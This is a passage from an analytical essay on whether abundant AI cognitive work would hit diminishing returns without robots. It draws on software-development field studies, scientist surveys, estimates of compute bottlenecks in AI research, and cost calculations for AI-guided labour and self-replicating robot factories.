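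Li and Bye have since estimated in more detail how many agents could run on the chips that manufacturers will produce from 2025 to 2027. They use forecasts of memory shipments to work out how many chips companies can build, then multiply by the number of agents each chip can run at once. They find that the chips could run 33 million to 171 million agents using the most capable models. Because agents work nights and weekends, they would supply as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. With a cheaper Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same chips could run 1.9 billion agents, which would supply as many hours as 8 billion full-time employees.

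The table applies the worked example to these numbers and compares them with Milkweed's billion human knowledge workers, assuming that an agent's hour is worth as much as a person's.

| AI workforce, in full-time employees | Fall in the value of cognitive work at σ = 0.5 | At σ = 1 | At σ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 million (best models, low estimate) | 16% | 8% | 2% |
| 700 million (best models, high estimate) | 53% | 30% | 8% |
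| 8 billion (cheaper model) | 97% | 77% | 22% |

A chip that earns ten times its cost is no longer worth adding once the value of its work has fallen by 90%. For a chip that earns fifty times its cost, the threshold is 98%. With the best models, the fall for chips shipped through 2027 would be well under 90%, even at σ = 0.5. With the cheaper model and σ = 0.5, it would already be more than 90% and close to 98%.

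The comparison almost certainly overstates the AI workforce of 2027. Agents work faster than people, but the quality of their work varies, and a cheaper model cannot do everything an expert can. Epoch AI earlier estimated that OpenAI could run about 7 million digital workers, but cautioned that this did not put 7 million jobs at risk, because people can do many tasks that AI cannot do with any amount of computing. Companies will also keep many chips for research, and delays in building data centres could leave others idle. However, better software could let each chip run more agents.

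Li and Bye run a separate check based on revenue. If leading AI companies keep increasing revenue fivefold a year, they will be bringing in about $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027. But if only a fifth of the chips served paying customers at current prices, they would bring in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion. Prices would have to fall by 62% to 81% for customers to buy all that work for $1 trillion. A company with an 80% margin could absorb most of that and still pay for the chips serving its customers, but it would have little left to pay for the other four-fifths. Li and Bye leave open whether demand will grow fast enough or the new chips will produce a glut of agents.

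## Field studies and surveys: where work piles up when AI does the thinking

Software development is already a small test of what happens when thinking becomes plentiful, because AI has multiplied the amount of code while people still do many of the later steps. Laboratory science is another test, and its later steps include physical work.

### From lines of code to finished software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share their work. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from exactly one year earlier, when fewer people could have been using such tools without the researchers knowing.

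They measured output at successive stages. A commit is a saved batch of changes. A pull request is a proposal to add changes to a project, and a colleague normally reviews it. A release is a finished version for users.

| Stage | Increase with autocomplete alone | Increase with autocomplete and AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | about 1,630% |
| Files changed | 51% | about 290% |
| Commits | 36% | about 180% |
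| Pull requests | 11% | about 150% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | about 50% |
| Releases | 10% | about 30% |

Developers may adopt a tool just as they are getting busier, which would inflate these numbers. To check for this, Demirer and colleagues looked at developers who adopted Docker, a programming tool without AI. Those developers' commits rose by 23% in the long run, far less than 180%.

To explain the shrinking gains, Demirer and colleagues model software as a chain of stages, each combining the previous stage's output with human effort through a CES formula. The autocomplete results fit best with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.25, which means that code and the human effort needed to turn it into a product combine in nearly fixed proportions. With their values, even unlimited code would raise releases by less than 10% if AI helped with nothing else, and the tripling of code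 from autocomplete already achieves almost all of that gain. AI agents raised releases further because they also took over some later steps, such as preparing whole pull requests. In this model, extra computing adds almost no value unless it is used for new tasks.

Demirer and colleagues call the exercise suggestive. They fit two numbers to five data points and assume both are the same at every stage. Their σ also measures something different from the σ in the stall argument, because writing code and reviewing it are both cognitive work. Their data on developers ends in December 2025, so it excludes the agents of 2026.

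### Twice the code for each reviewer

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company whose technology chief set a target in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. They analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The researchers estimate that AI accounts for a 1.5-fold increase and possibly for the whole rise. They cannot tell whether AI caused the rest because that part of the increase reached all developers at once.

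Pull requests tripled, but the number of people reviewing them grew by only half, so each reviewer had twice as many to handle. The company coped mainly by letting AI do more of the reviewing. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. People also commented less and were more likely to simply approve the changes.

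The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes fell slightly, so quality did not obviously suffer, though this measure would miss defects that take a long time to surface. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) describes similar pressure on reviewers, citing data that the software firm Faros AI collected from more than 10,000 developers. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests, but reviews took 91% longer and the teams completed only 21% more tasks.

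The company's AI bills give a rough measure of the return on extra computing. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on its main coding tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer, about twentyfold, while pull requests per developer rose 1.7-fold. Each doubling of spending therefore came with a little under one-fifth of a doubling in pull requests, close to Shulman's historical ratio for computing and revenue. This comparison understates the returns because it leaves out spending on an older tool the company was phasing out and because the typical pull request grew larger.

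Falling returns did not make the spending unprofitable, either. For an engineer who earns $250,000 a year, $856 is about 4% of monthly pay, so a gain of 5% in useful work would cover it. Companies that have already put AI to its best uses can still be far from the point where spending more would lose money.

### Apps that few people open

Demirer and colleagues also checked whether people used the additional software. Apple's App Store added 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month before the spring of 2025 and about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for Google's Chrome browser more than doubled between 2023 and mid-2026, to 13,000 a month. New apps in Google's Android store recovered modestly after a long decline.

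As the number of new apps rose, their total use stayed flat or fell in all three stores. Demirer and colleagues measured use by adding up the downloads, or the number of ratings for Apple, that each month's new apps received in their first three months. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%.

The extra apps may have been poor, because writing code is only part of making a good product. In that case, better AI could solve the problem by testing and polishing them. Or the apps may have been as good as before, but people had no more time to try them. Better AI would then mostly help new apps take users from old ones. Demirer and colleagues can't tell which explanation is right.

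The second possibility matters for the high estimates of σ because, in Barnett's optimistic case, output rises 300-fold only if people want hundreds of times more of what thinking alone can provide. Phone apps are a reasonable place to look for such demand, since many are free and quick to download, and so far there is no sign of it. But the evidence covers barely a year of AI agents and leaves out software that companies write for their own use. Such software, like a program that automates an insurer's claims department, doesn't depend on people having free time to use it.

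### Ideas waiting for experiments

In *AI in Science* (2026), Codreanu, Imas and colleagues surveyed 637 American and British scientists, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% reported a larger backlog of untested hypotheses than before, and 25% a smaller one. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall notes that the scientists came from online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users.

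A longer list of ideas does not prove that laboratories are the constraint. About 44% of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research in the past two years. But *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) reports that only about a quarter said physical experiments or data collection held them up, rising to about a third in the physical sciences and engineering. Some data collection, such as downloading records, isn't physical.

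Drug research shows the gap between designing and testing more clearly. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* describes two AI systems, Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist and Robin, from the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse. They took hours to do reading, hypothesis refinement and data interpretation that would usually take a research team weeks or months. Robin also found a possible treatment for dry macular degeneration, an age-related eye disease that blinds many people.

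A candidate drug still has to go through tests in cells, animals and patients. Suppose that designing a drug takes three months and testing it takes six years. Cutting the design work to a day would shorten the project by only 4%. AI could save much more time by choosing candidates that are less likely to fail, because failed drugs use up laboratory and hospital time too. Thinking would then replace some physical work. Codreanu and colleagues did not measure the quality of the hypotheses in the backlog, so their survey can't show whether AI is choosing better candidates.

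Automated laboratories have not yet removed the delay. James Zou, a Stanford data scientist who has built virtual laboratories run by AI, told Hall that physical automated laboratories can handle only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry. Work with animals is much harder to automate, and the existing laboratories can be prohibitively expensive. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes experimental testing as still slow and costly.

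Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) estimates how much scientific output would grow if AI did all research work except physical work. Researchers in biology, chemistry and materials science spend about 40% of their time on physical work, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026). In these fields, the model predicts three to four times as much output from the same research budget. In fields such as computing and mathematics, it predicts 15 to 16 times as much.

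A simpler calculation gives a similar answer for laboratory science. If physical work takes 40% of a scientist's time and AI takes over the other 60%, the scientist can do 2.5 times as many experiments. Any further gain has to come from elsewhere, such as better-chosen experiments or cheaper laboratory staff. Once AI did all the non-physical work, robots that could run experiments would add a great deal, while using more chips for non-physical work would have little effect. These are predictions, though. With the AI of late 2026, Anthropic's model gives a gain of only 1.41 times in chemistry and 1.96 times in computing, even if every scientist used that AI.

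### Which bottlenecks robots would relieve

Robots would directly relieve only the shortage of physical labor. They could prepare samples, run instruments overnight and look after more experiments at once. But some of the waiting would remain, because robots can't make cells divide faster or show sooner whether a patient is still well after a year. Part of the delay in drug trials comes from paperwork. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) suggests that AI could speed up the search for suitable patients by reading their medical records.

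Software can take over some human review without robots. The same paper describes how programs such as Lean, which check mathematical proofs line by line, removed a critical bottleneck in theoretical computer science. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI reviewers took over much of the checking within months.

Checking AI's work still takes up a lot of scientists' time. Hall reports that 46% of those who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of that time verifying the results. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) found that 1,819 academic scientists asked for clarification, checks or changes after about a third of their requests to ChatGPT. More reliable AI would reduce this burden, except where the only way to check an answer is to run an experiment. Codreanu told Gamble that he expects people to remain necessary for validation, at least in the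 short and medium term.

The stall argument assumes AI can do nearly all cognitive work, which presumably includes reviewing code as well as writing it. A shortage of human reviewers therefore shows that today's AI falls short of that assumption. The shortage may even increase demand for chips, since AI reviewers need computing power too.

Limited demand is harder to fix. If people have all the apps they can use, neither robots nor better reviewers will make them want more. Robots might help indirectly by letting AI do other work, such as building houses or caring for the elderly, which many people would buy more of at a lower price.

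The software studies are therefore good evidence that returns fall when AI increases the output of only one step in a process. But they do little to show that robots are the remedy, because software development involves almost no physical work. The case for robots depends more on laboratory science, where most of the evidence so far comes from surveys and models.

### Too small to see in national statistics

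In a 2026 essay on his blog Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith describes recent growth in national productivity (the value of output per hour worked) as "decently robust" but "nothing really amazing", though one might expect AI to have a visible effect if it is already so capable. He writes that machines have overtaken people at much of mathematics, yet slightly more Americans drive long-distance lorries than a decade ago.

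Smith considers whether intelligence itself has diminishing returns. Data contains a limited amount of information, and in chaotic systems a tiny error in measuring the present can ruin a forecast, no matter how clever the forecaster is. The stall argument is about a different problem, since it concerns how many minds are at work rather than how able each one is.

Smith still expects large gains, partly because companies can keep building more AI workers, which they cannot do with people. He accepts that physical tasks would also require building robots, but he thinks AI could improve factories in the meantime. A company that refines rare earths, for example, could record everything its workers and machines do, and AI could suggest hundreds of small changes to the process. The same workers would then produce more, which would be a form of the escape through invention.

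A simpler explanation for the modest productivity figures is that AI still does a small share of all work. For *AI and Time at Work*, Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 38,375 American adults in the summer of 2026. In the survey, 55% of workers did not use AI regularly. Another 9% said it saved them eight or more hours a week, and this group accounted for more than half of all the hours saved.

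If those 9% saved ten hours each on average, the saving would be less than 1.8 hours a week per American worker, or under 5% of a typical working week. Spread over three years, that would add at most about one and a half percentage points a year to productivity growth, and less if people didn't spend all the saved time working.

We can learn almost nothing about σ from a contribution this small. If all the saved time came from cognitive work, AI would have increased the economy's supply of cognitive work by up to about 14%. In the worked example, this increase raises output by 4.4% at σ = 0.5 and by 4.7% at σ = 4. Over three years, the difference is about a tenth of a percentage point of growth a year, which is too small to detect in national statistics.

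## Evidence from AI research: whether AI can keep improving on the chips it has

If businesses ran out of profitable work for another chip, an AI company could still use the chips it already had to search for better software that would run on those same chips. An intelligence explosion could then continue without new chips or robots.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the chips OpenAI uses to run its models could do the work of 2 million to 200 million researchers, if AI reached expert level without becoming more expensive to run.

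### Software first, factories last

Shulman told Patel in *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)* that he expected software to matter most in an intelligence explosion, because software improvements can be applied to existing chips immediately. He expected chip design to come next. AI could do the work of a million chip designers, compared with the roughly 10,000 Nvidia employs, but only new chips would benefit. New chip factories would come last because they can take years to build.

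Research also gets harder as the easy discoveries run out. Progress accelerates only if each doubling of AI's abilities takes less than a doubling of research effort. Shulman gives the example of computer hardware, where research effort grew 18-fold while computing per dollar improved a millionfold. That is about 20 doublings of performance for about four doublings of effort. If the computers had done the research themselves, each doubling of performance would have doubled the research workforce, far more than the next doubling required.

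Researchers call the same ratio for AI software r. Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If r equals the average of those estimates and AI does all the research, the first doubling of software quality would take 4.5 months, and each later doubling would take 76% as long as the one before. After about 17 months, progress would be ten times as fast as today.

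That calculation assumes no other bottleneck, and the estimates of r are uncertain. For two of the three areas, the 90% range extends well below 1. The data also come from years when computing was growing rapidly, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have depended on extra chips. If so, r would be lower with a fixed stock of chips.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* separates two things that have to improve: the range of research tasks AI can do, and the amount of work each chip does on those tasks. Its central estimate of the return to research is 3.45 for the range of tasks but only 1.07 for the work per chip, barely above the threshold for an explosion. These estimates suggest that AI is more likely to run short of additional work from each chip than of tasks it can learn. An explosion occurs in 49% of simulations that draw on the published evidence,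 but the simulations leave out the chips that research needs for training and experiments, so this figure shouldn't be read as a probability.

Experience so far suggests that AI does not yet improve AI research enough for progress to accelerate without more staff or chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* uses an index that combines AI's scores on many tests. With staff and chips fixed, progress would accelerate if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain in productivity while the company's models rose by 16 points, which works out at 9% a point, compounded.

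A fourfold gain is probably too high. Anthropic reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. From this, Kwa (2026), writing for the AI evaluator METR, calculates that researchers became more than twice as productive, though some of his colleagues disagree. If productivity exactly doubled over the same 16 points, the gain would be only 4% a point. But that is an average over the past, and the current rate may be higher. According to Chan and colleagues, the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

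### Can better thinking replace experiments?

AI research also faces a shortage of physical capacity. Researchers usually have to train a model with a new training method to find out whether it works, and that takes chips. A million AI researchers could come up with a long list of ideas in a day, but they would then have to wait for the experiments. Clever researchers might shorten this wait by designing smaller experiments or skipping the ones likely to fail.

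Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe the rate at which algorithms improve as

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

A is the quality of the algorithms, K is the computing power available for experiments, and L is research labour from people and AI. F combines K and L through the CES formula. θ sets the overall scale, φ measures how past discoveries affect the difficulty of new ones, and λ is below 1 if people or AIs working at the same time duplicate one another's work. Epoch AI suggests that the difficulty of dividing up research may matter much more once AI makes research labour grow very quickly.

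Suppose AI can do all the research labour, so that doubling A doubles the number of AI researchers a company can run, while K stays fixed. The condition for an explosion then depends on σ between experiments and labour.

- If σ is above 1, labour can take over from experiments, and an explosion needs φ + λ > 1. This is the same as r > 1, since r = λ/(1 − φ).
- If σ is exactly 1 and experiments have a weight of γ, it needs φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1. With γ at one-half, r would have to exceed 2, more than any of the three central estimates.
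- If σ is below 1, the fixed supply of experiments limits research, and an explosion needs φ > 1. Discoveries would have to make later ones so much easier that human researchers alone could set off an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

To estimate σ, they collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, giving 27 observations that each cover one company in one year. A company that minimizes its research costs will use more computing per employee when computing gets cheaper relative to wages. If that relative price falls by 1% and computing per employee rises by 2%, σ is 2.

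Their first calculation counts all research computing equally and gives σ = 2.58, which makes computing and researchers strong substitutes. Their second counts how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, and gives σ = −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value near zero would make experiments and researchers nearly perfect complements.

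Both results come from the same history. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies bought so much more of it that its share of research spending rose, which looks like companies substituting computing for researchers. But the largest models grew faster than the price of computing fell, so an experiment at that scale became more expensive. If companies spent a growing share of their budgets on experiments even as each one cost more, researchers were probably a poor substitute for experiments.

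A later estimate adjusts the first calculation for better software, which lets the same chip run more experiments and so lowers the effective price of computing below the rental price. If software efficiency doubled every eight months, the same data give σ = 0.89, with a standard error of 0.10. The adjustment doesn't affect the second calculation, because better software reduces the computing needed for the experiments and for the largest training runs in the same proportion.

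Earlier arguments relied on evidence from other industries. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch AI's argument that a σ of 0.7, estimated for labour and capital in American manufacturing, would be low enough to make a software-only explosion fizzle out. The table shows how much unlimited AI researchers could raise total research effort with a fixed supply of experiments, assuming experiments and labour start with equal weight.

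| Basis of the estimate | σ | Largest possible rise in research effort |
|---|---|---|
| All research computing | 2.58 | no limit |
| Research computing, corrected for better software | 0.89 | about 270-fold |
| Labour and capital in US manufacturing | 0.7 | fivefold |
| Experiments near the largest scale | about 0 | none |

At σ = 2.58, an AI company could keep improving its models without buying more chips. If σ were near zero, every increase in research effort would require more chips for experiments, so chip production would limit the speed of the software loop.

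The middle estimate is below 1, but the 270-fold limit it implies still leaves room for an enormous acceleration. And if better software reduces the compute needed for experiments as quickly as the compute needed to run AI researchers, the number of experiments can grow too. Both inputs then grow at the same rate, neither becomes scarce, and r > 1 is enough for an explosion at any σ. Efficiency might not improve equally fast for both, though, since experiments mostly involve training models, while AI researchers are models that have already been trained.

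None of these estimates deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had to guess many of the wages and chip types. They also had data on how computing was split between research and training for only one company in one year, so they assumed that research always used a third as much computing as training. In the second calculation, this assumption holds constant the number of large experiments, which is one of the two inputs under study.

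The assumed ratio also looks doubtful, because Epoch AI finds that final training runs use only a minority of research and development computing at OpenAI and at the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai. The error would matter little if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

Much therefore depends on how well small experiments predict results in large models. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already make some predictions from very small models. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites evidence that algorithms have improved faster at large scale, by about 2.5-fold a year compared with 1.5-fold for small models. If the best new algorithms worked only on ever larger models, a company with a fixed number of chips would soon be unable to use them. However, researchers may have found such algorithms because they expected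 more chips every year. A shortage would give them a reason to look for improvements that work without more chips.

### Who would pay for the research

AI companies have to pay every month even for a fixed stock of chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of theirs from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026). If sales fell far enough, a company could lose the chips it has as well as the chance to add more.

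Investors have covered much of the cost so far. According to figures compiled by Epoch AI, Anthropic had revenue of about $4.5 billion in 2025 and expenses of about $9.7 billion, including $4.1 billion for training models. Without any training it would still have lost about $1 billion, so investors in effect paid for all the training. Customers were beginning to pay for the research by the second quarter of 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO, potentially beating OpenAI to Wall Street* reports that the company was by then projecting an operating profit of $559 million, a margin of about 5%.

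If chips earned less from customers, AI companies would have less revenue to spend on research, but chips would also be cheaper to rent, and companies could use those no longer serving customers for experiments. Long contracts would delay some of the savings. For example, InterCapital, an investment firm, reports that Anthropic has committed to spend more than $100 billion with Amazon's cloud business over ten years.

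The harder problem is that a chip used for research earns nothing today, so investors will pay for it only if they expect better models to bring in more money later. If the world already has more thinking than it can use, a model that produces thinking at lower cost may not bring in more. Research that lets AI do new kinds of work would keep its value, and research on controlling robots could become more attractive. A stall in ordinary demand might therefore shift AI research toward these areas before stopping it.

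Shulman expects investors to decide one step at a time whether the next, larger model is likely to earn enough to justify its cost. In his account of how AI could stall, companies spend about $100 billion on training, software progress slows, and companies run out of researchers to recruit from other fields. Spending on AI could then grow only about as fast as the economy.

Cash reserves could fund research for a while. Anthropic raised $65 billion shortly before it filed to go public in June 2026, according to Wealth Professional's *Anthropic files for IPO as AI giant nears $1T valuation*. Its projected profit and margin imply costs of about $10.6 billion in the second quarter. If all $65 billion were available in cash and costs stayed at that level, the money would last about 18 months with no sales, or just over three years if sales halved. But if sales halved and research needed so many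 more chips that costs tripled each year, the money would run out in about 14 months.

The value of σ in AI research also determines how long the money lasts. If researchers' work can replace experiments, costs can stay flat, and 18 months is about how long Chan and colleagues' tenfold acceleration would take once AI did all the research. If it can't, the company would need new chips just as customer demand for them was falling. Demand for research computing is growing now. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* quotes OpenAI's statement in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by coding AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

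Governments could provide more money for longer, especially if they feared that a rival would gain a military lead. Chan and colleagues note that AI companies already deploy more capital, as a share of US GDP, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. Replacing all that investment would take a larger public programme than either. Running existing chips would be much cheaper, and a government could do so for years without any sales.

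### Practice outside the data centre

Even with enough chips and money, AI that improves itself inside a data centre might become very good at AI research and little else. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that AI gets good only at what it can practise, and that most useful skills require practice in the real world. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being reliable once people make it a target. Reed expects an isolated AI to raise its test scores without becoming generally more capable.

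Reed starts from the uneven abilities of current models. They program well because the internet contains a vast amount of code, so learning to predict the text is close to learning the job. For most other work, the available text describes the task but doesn't record anyone doing it. Reed compares this to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. No archive shows, step by step, how thousands of people raised money for a company or negotiated with an armed group.

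One objection is that better algorithms could learn from far fewer examples. Reed replies that this doesn't help when there are no relevant examples. Another objection is that AI could create its own practice material in simulations. But it would need a way to tell whether it was improving, and automatic tests can mislead. Reed cites a study of a popular programming test in which the software's maintainers would have rejected almost half the solutions that an automatic grader accepted. He also thinks some information doesn't exist until people act, so no simulation can show whether customers will like a new product if they don't yet know themselves.

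Reed admits that part of his argument is a guess. Even if it is right, he thinks very capable AI is still possible but would arrive more slowly, as companies put AI to work in one field after another and collected data on the results.

Most of this contact with the world doesn't require robots. An AI can practise selling, managing or negotiating with its existing users through an ordinary computer. A surplus of AI thinking might even help, because cheaper AI would be worth trying in more kinds of work. Reed's argument is therefore a strong reason to doubt that AI could become generally capable in secret within a few months, but a weaker reason to expect a stall without robots.

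The best reply to Reed is that learning quickly is the only general skill an AI needs to practise in the data centre. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that a system built for narrow research goals might discover algorithms that learn from very few examples and keep learning while in use. Progress in a narrow area could then spread rapidly to many others. Such an AI would still need experience of each new job, but perhaps days instead of years, and thousands of copies could gain experience at the same time and share what they learned.

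Reed anticipates this reply and doubts that researchers could recognise a good learning algorithm without a wide range of real problems to test it on. But researchers could test it on subjects they had kept out of its training, such as an unfamiliar game, programming language or branch of mathematics, and measure how quickly it improved. Success would show that the algorithm can learn new things from clear and rapid feedback. It would be weaker evidence that the algorithm could learn jobs where feedback is slow or ambiguous, such as running a company or developing a drug.

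The part of Reed's argument about physical skills bears most directly on robots. An AI can practice a grip in simulation, but it has to try the grip on real objects to find out whether the simulation was right. Without robots, that experience would have to come from people, for example through recordings of their hands as they work.

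## Cost calculations: human hands directed by AI, and robots that build robots

Until capable robots arrive, AI would have to rely on human hands. Shulman expects office staff to switch to manual tasks, and he told Patel that AI could also coach low-paid workers around the world through the billions of smartphones that already exist. Average world income is about $10,000 a year, while skilled workers in rich countries can earn more than $100,000, so he sees room for typical productivity to rise five- or tenfold.

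He admits that this ignores the time it would take to build tools for all those workers. The omission matters because workers in poor countries often earn less for lack of cranes, good roads and reliable electricity, which advice through a headset cannot provide.

### Tenfold output without robots

Davidson and Hadshar make a more detailed estimate in a 2025 Forethought note, which they describe as rough. They estimate that better workers would double physical output, better-run firms would triple it, and office workers switching to manual jobs would double it again. Multiplied together, these gains would increase output 12-fold, which they round to about 10.

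The figure for better workers comes from studies of how much output varies among people within a firm. In two studies, workers three standard deviations above the mean, roughly the best one in 700, produced 1.6 and 1.9 times the average. To achieve the estimated gain, AI would have to raise everyone to about that level. Coaching can correct a worker's technique but can't give them another person's strength, and a faster worker on an assembly line adds little output unless the whole line speeds up. However, Davidson and Hadshar point out that even today's best workers may be below the limits of human productivity.

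The tripling from better-run firms is the hardest of the three to defend. Davidson and Hadshar cite studies in which firms two standard deviations above average are 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive. But researchers usually measure a firm's productivity in money. McKinsey's *How just a few companies can power national productivity*, for example, uses value added per employee. By that measure, a firm can rank high because it sells something nobody else can make, even if its workers each handle no more material than workers elsewhere.

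The McKinsey Global Institute found that productivity growth came more from bold strategic moves and changes in what firms sell than from efficiency. Fortune cites Nvidia as a standout and says such firms are generally not the most efficient. Other firms could copy Nvidia's planning methods without earning Nvidia's revenue per employee, because part of that revenue comes from being ahead of them.

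Good practice also spreads slowly. The World Economic Forum (2017) describes highly productive firms operating beside unproductive ones and says that something is preventing innovations from spreading. Amundsen and Poschke (2026), in *Top productivity dynamics*, find that Canadian and European firms that reach the top 1% tend to stay there. AI advisers could close the gap quickly if other firms merely lack know-how, but advice will help much less if the leaders have better equipment, locations or patents.

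The gains also overlap, since the best firms are productive partly because they employ the best workers. Suppose a top firm's staff are 1.4 times as productive as average staff. Better management then accounts for a factor of only 2.1, and better workers and better firms together raise productivity by a factor of 4.3 instead of 6.

The gain from extra manual workers depends on how many people do office work now. Barnett estimates that 34% of American tasks are remote, so moving everyone who does them to on-site work would make the on-site workforce 1.5 times as large. Korinek and colleagues put 62% of American workers in cognitive occupations, which would make it 2.6 times as large. Forethought's doubling lies between the two. But the new workers would need machines. If labour receives two-thirds of income and σ is 1, twice as many workers using the same machines produce only 1.6 times as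 much.

Physical output rises about fourfold using the low end of every range and about 19-fold using the high end, before any correction for overlap or missing machines. None of these figures comes from a trial of AI guiding manual workers. Workers might also refuse to be guided this way. Davidson and Hadshar accept that higher productivity could mean people lose some freedom, and the journalist Timothy Lee told Asterisk that he hoped people would not put up with being told exactly what to do through an earpiece.

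A chip's value depends on the ratio of cognitive work to physical capacity, so ten times the capacity supports about ten times as many chips. In the worked example at σ = 0.5, the stopping point moves from 10.2 to 102 times the initial cognitive work. A stock of chips that doubles every year would take another 3.3 years to reach the new stopping point, or two years if capacity rises only fourfold. AI-directed human labour could therefore postpone a stall by a few years, but only once.

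### How quickly factories could copy themselves

Robots could keep physical capacity growing by building the machines for the next round of growth. Forethought estimates the first doubling time in two ways, assuming that AI can already control the machines.

One method compares what factories produce with what they are worth. American manufacturers produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of physical capital. (Forethought gives both figures in billions, but they must be trillions, because manufacturing is about a tenth of the US economy, which was then about $26 trillion.) If all that output were new factories and equipment, manufacturers could duplicate their capital in 5.4/2.6 = 2.1 years.

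Davidson and Hadshar then adjust for labour and management. Human labour makes up very roughly half the cost of producing physical capital. Robots would cost something too, but Davidson and Hadshar expect round-the-clock operation to outweigh this. They also think superhuman management could shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four. With these adjustments, they estimate a doubling time of about one year or less.

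The simple division leaves out two effects that nearly cancel. New factories would start producing before the doubling was complete, which shortens it to 1.4 years, but replacing a tenth of the machines each year as they wear out lengthens it to 1.8 years. The share of output that goes into growth matters more. If half went to consumer goods, doubling would take about five years. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives an example with more reinvestment, in which factories can copy themselves in two years, three-quarters of them are used for this, and their number doubles every 2.5 years.

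Factories also depend on mines and power stations, which tend to need more capital for each dollar of output. Binder, whom Moorhouse (2026) interviews about his method in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, accounts for these links with input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others. Forethought summarises the result as a doubling roughly every year if labour were free, even under conservative assumptions and heavy regulation. A reader who reposted the interview objected that this makes an industrial explosion possible but is very little evidence of how likely it is. The objection is fair, because free labour requires robots that may not arrive.

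### Why a five-month payback does not mean a five-month doubling

Forethought's other method starts with a humanoid robot that costs $100,000. An American manual labourer earns about $40,000 a year. The robot works three times as many hours as an average worker and does twice as much per hour, so it does $240,000 of work a year. Its payback time is five months.

Running costs lengthen the payback time a little. Todd (2025), in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, expects these costs to fall below $1 an hour eventually, but thinks the AI alone might cost up to $10 an hour at first. At 6,000 hours of work a year, that would be $60,000, making the payback time nearly seven months.

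Robots also wear out. *Humanoid Robots*, an article from the robot maker Robust.AI, assumes a working life of three years, with a repair every six months. If the world's stock of robots doubled every two years and each robot lasted three years, about 35% of new robots would replace worn-out ones.

The cost of new factories makes a much larger difference. The $100,000 price includes only a small share of a factory's cost, because the maker spreads that cost over perhaps ten years of production. Once existing factories are at full capacity, doubling the stock of robots in one year means building new factories and recovering their cost from a single year's output, so the factory cost per robot rises tenfold.

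Let k be the share of a robot's price that pays for factories and machines, and T the doubling time in years. A robot earns enough in that time to pay for another robot, including its share of new factories, when

240,000 × T = 100,000 × [(1 − k) + k × 10/T]

| Share of the price that pays for factories and machines (k) | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5 months |
| 20% | 13 months |
| 50% | 19 months |
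| 100% | just over 2 years |

Davidson and Hadshar reach a similar range of one to two years without specifying k. They add that a five-month doubling would require building factories in weeks instead of one to two years, which would be extremely expensive and might be impossible with current technology.

They then reduce the estimate to about a year or less, because human thinking may make up half the cost of building a robot and AI could supply it almost for free. That looks slightly optimistic, because in the formula above with k at 50%, halving every cost shortens the doubling time from 19 months to 13. They suggest a doubling time of about a year in the main text, but "a few years" at the end of the appendix.

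Shulman makes the same tenfold correction for factories but expects other savings to cancel it. He starts with a $50,000 robot that does a few hundred thousand dollars of work a year. He told Patel that mass production, better designs and free cognitive work by AI could cut the robot's cost by a factor of ten or more, so the number of robots could double in less than a year and later in months.

These calculations all use today's prices. A robot can earn $240,000 a year only while a labourer's work is worth $40,000. If robots became so common that the value of this work halved, the payback time would at least double, and heavy demand for land, copper and motors would lengthen it further. Growth in the number of robots would therefore also stop eventually if something they need stayed scarce. But robots would still build factories just as fast when their labour was cheap, so the payback time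 could become long while the physical doubling time stayed short.

### A billion robots from car factories

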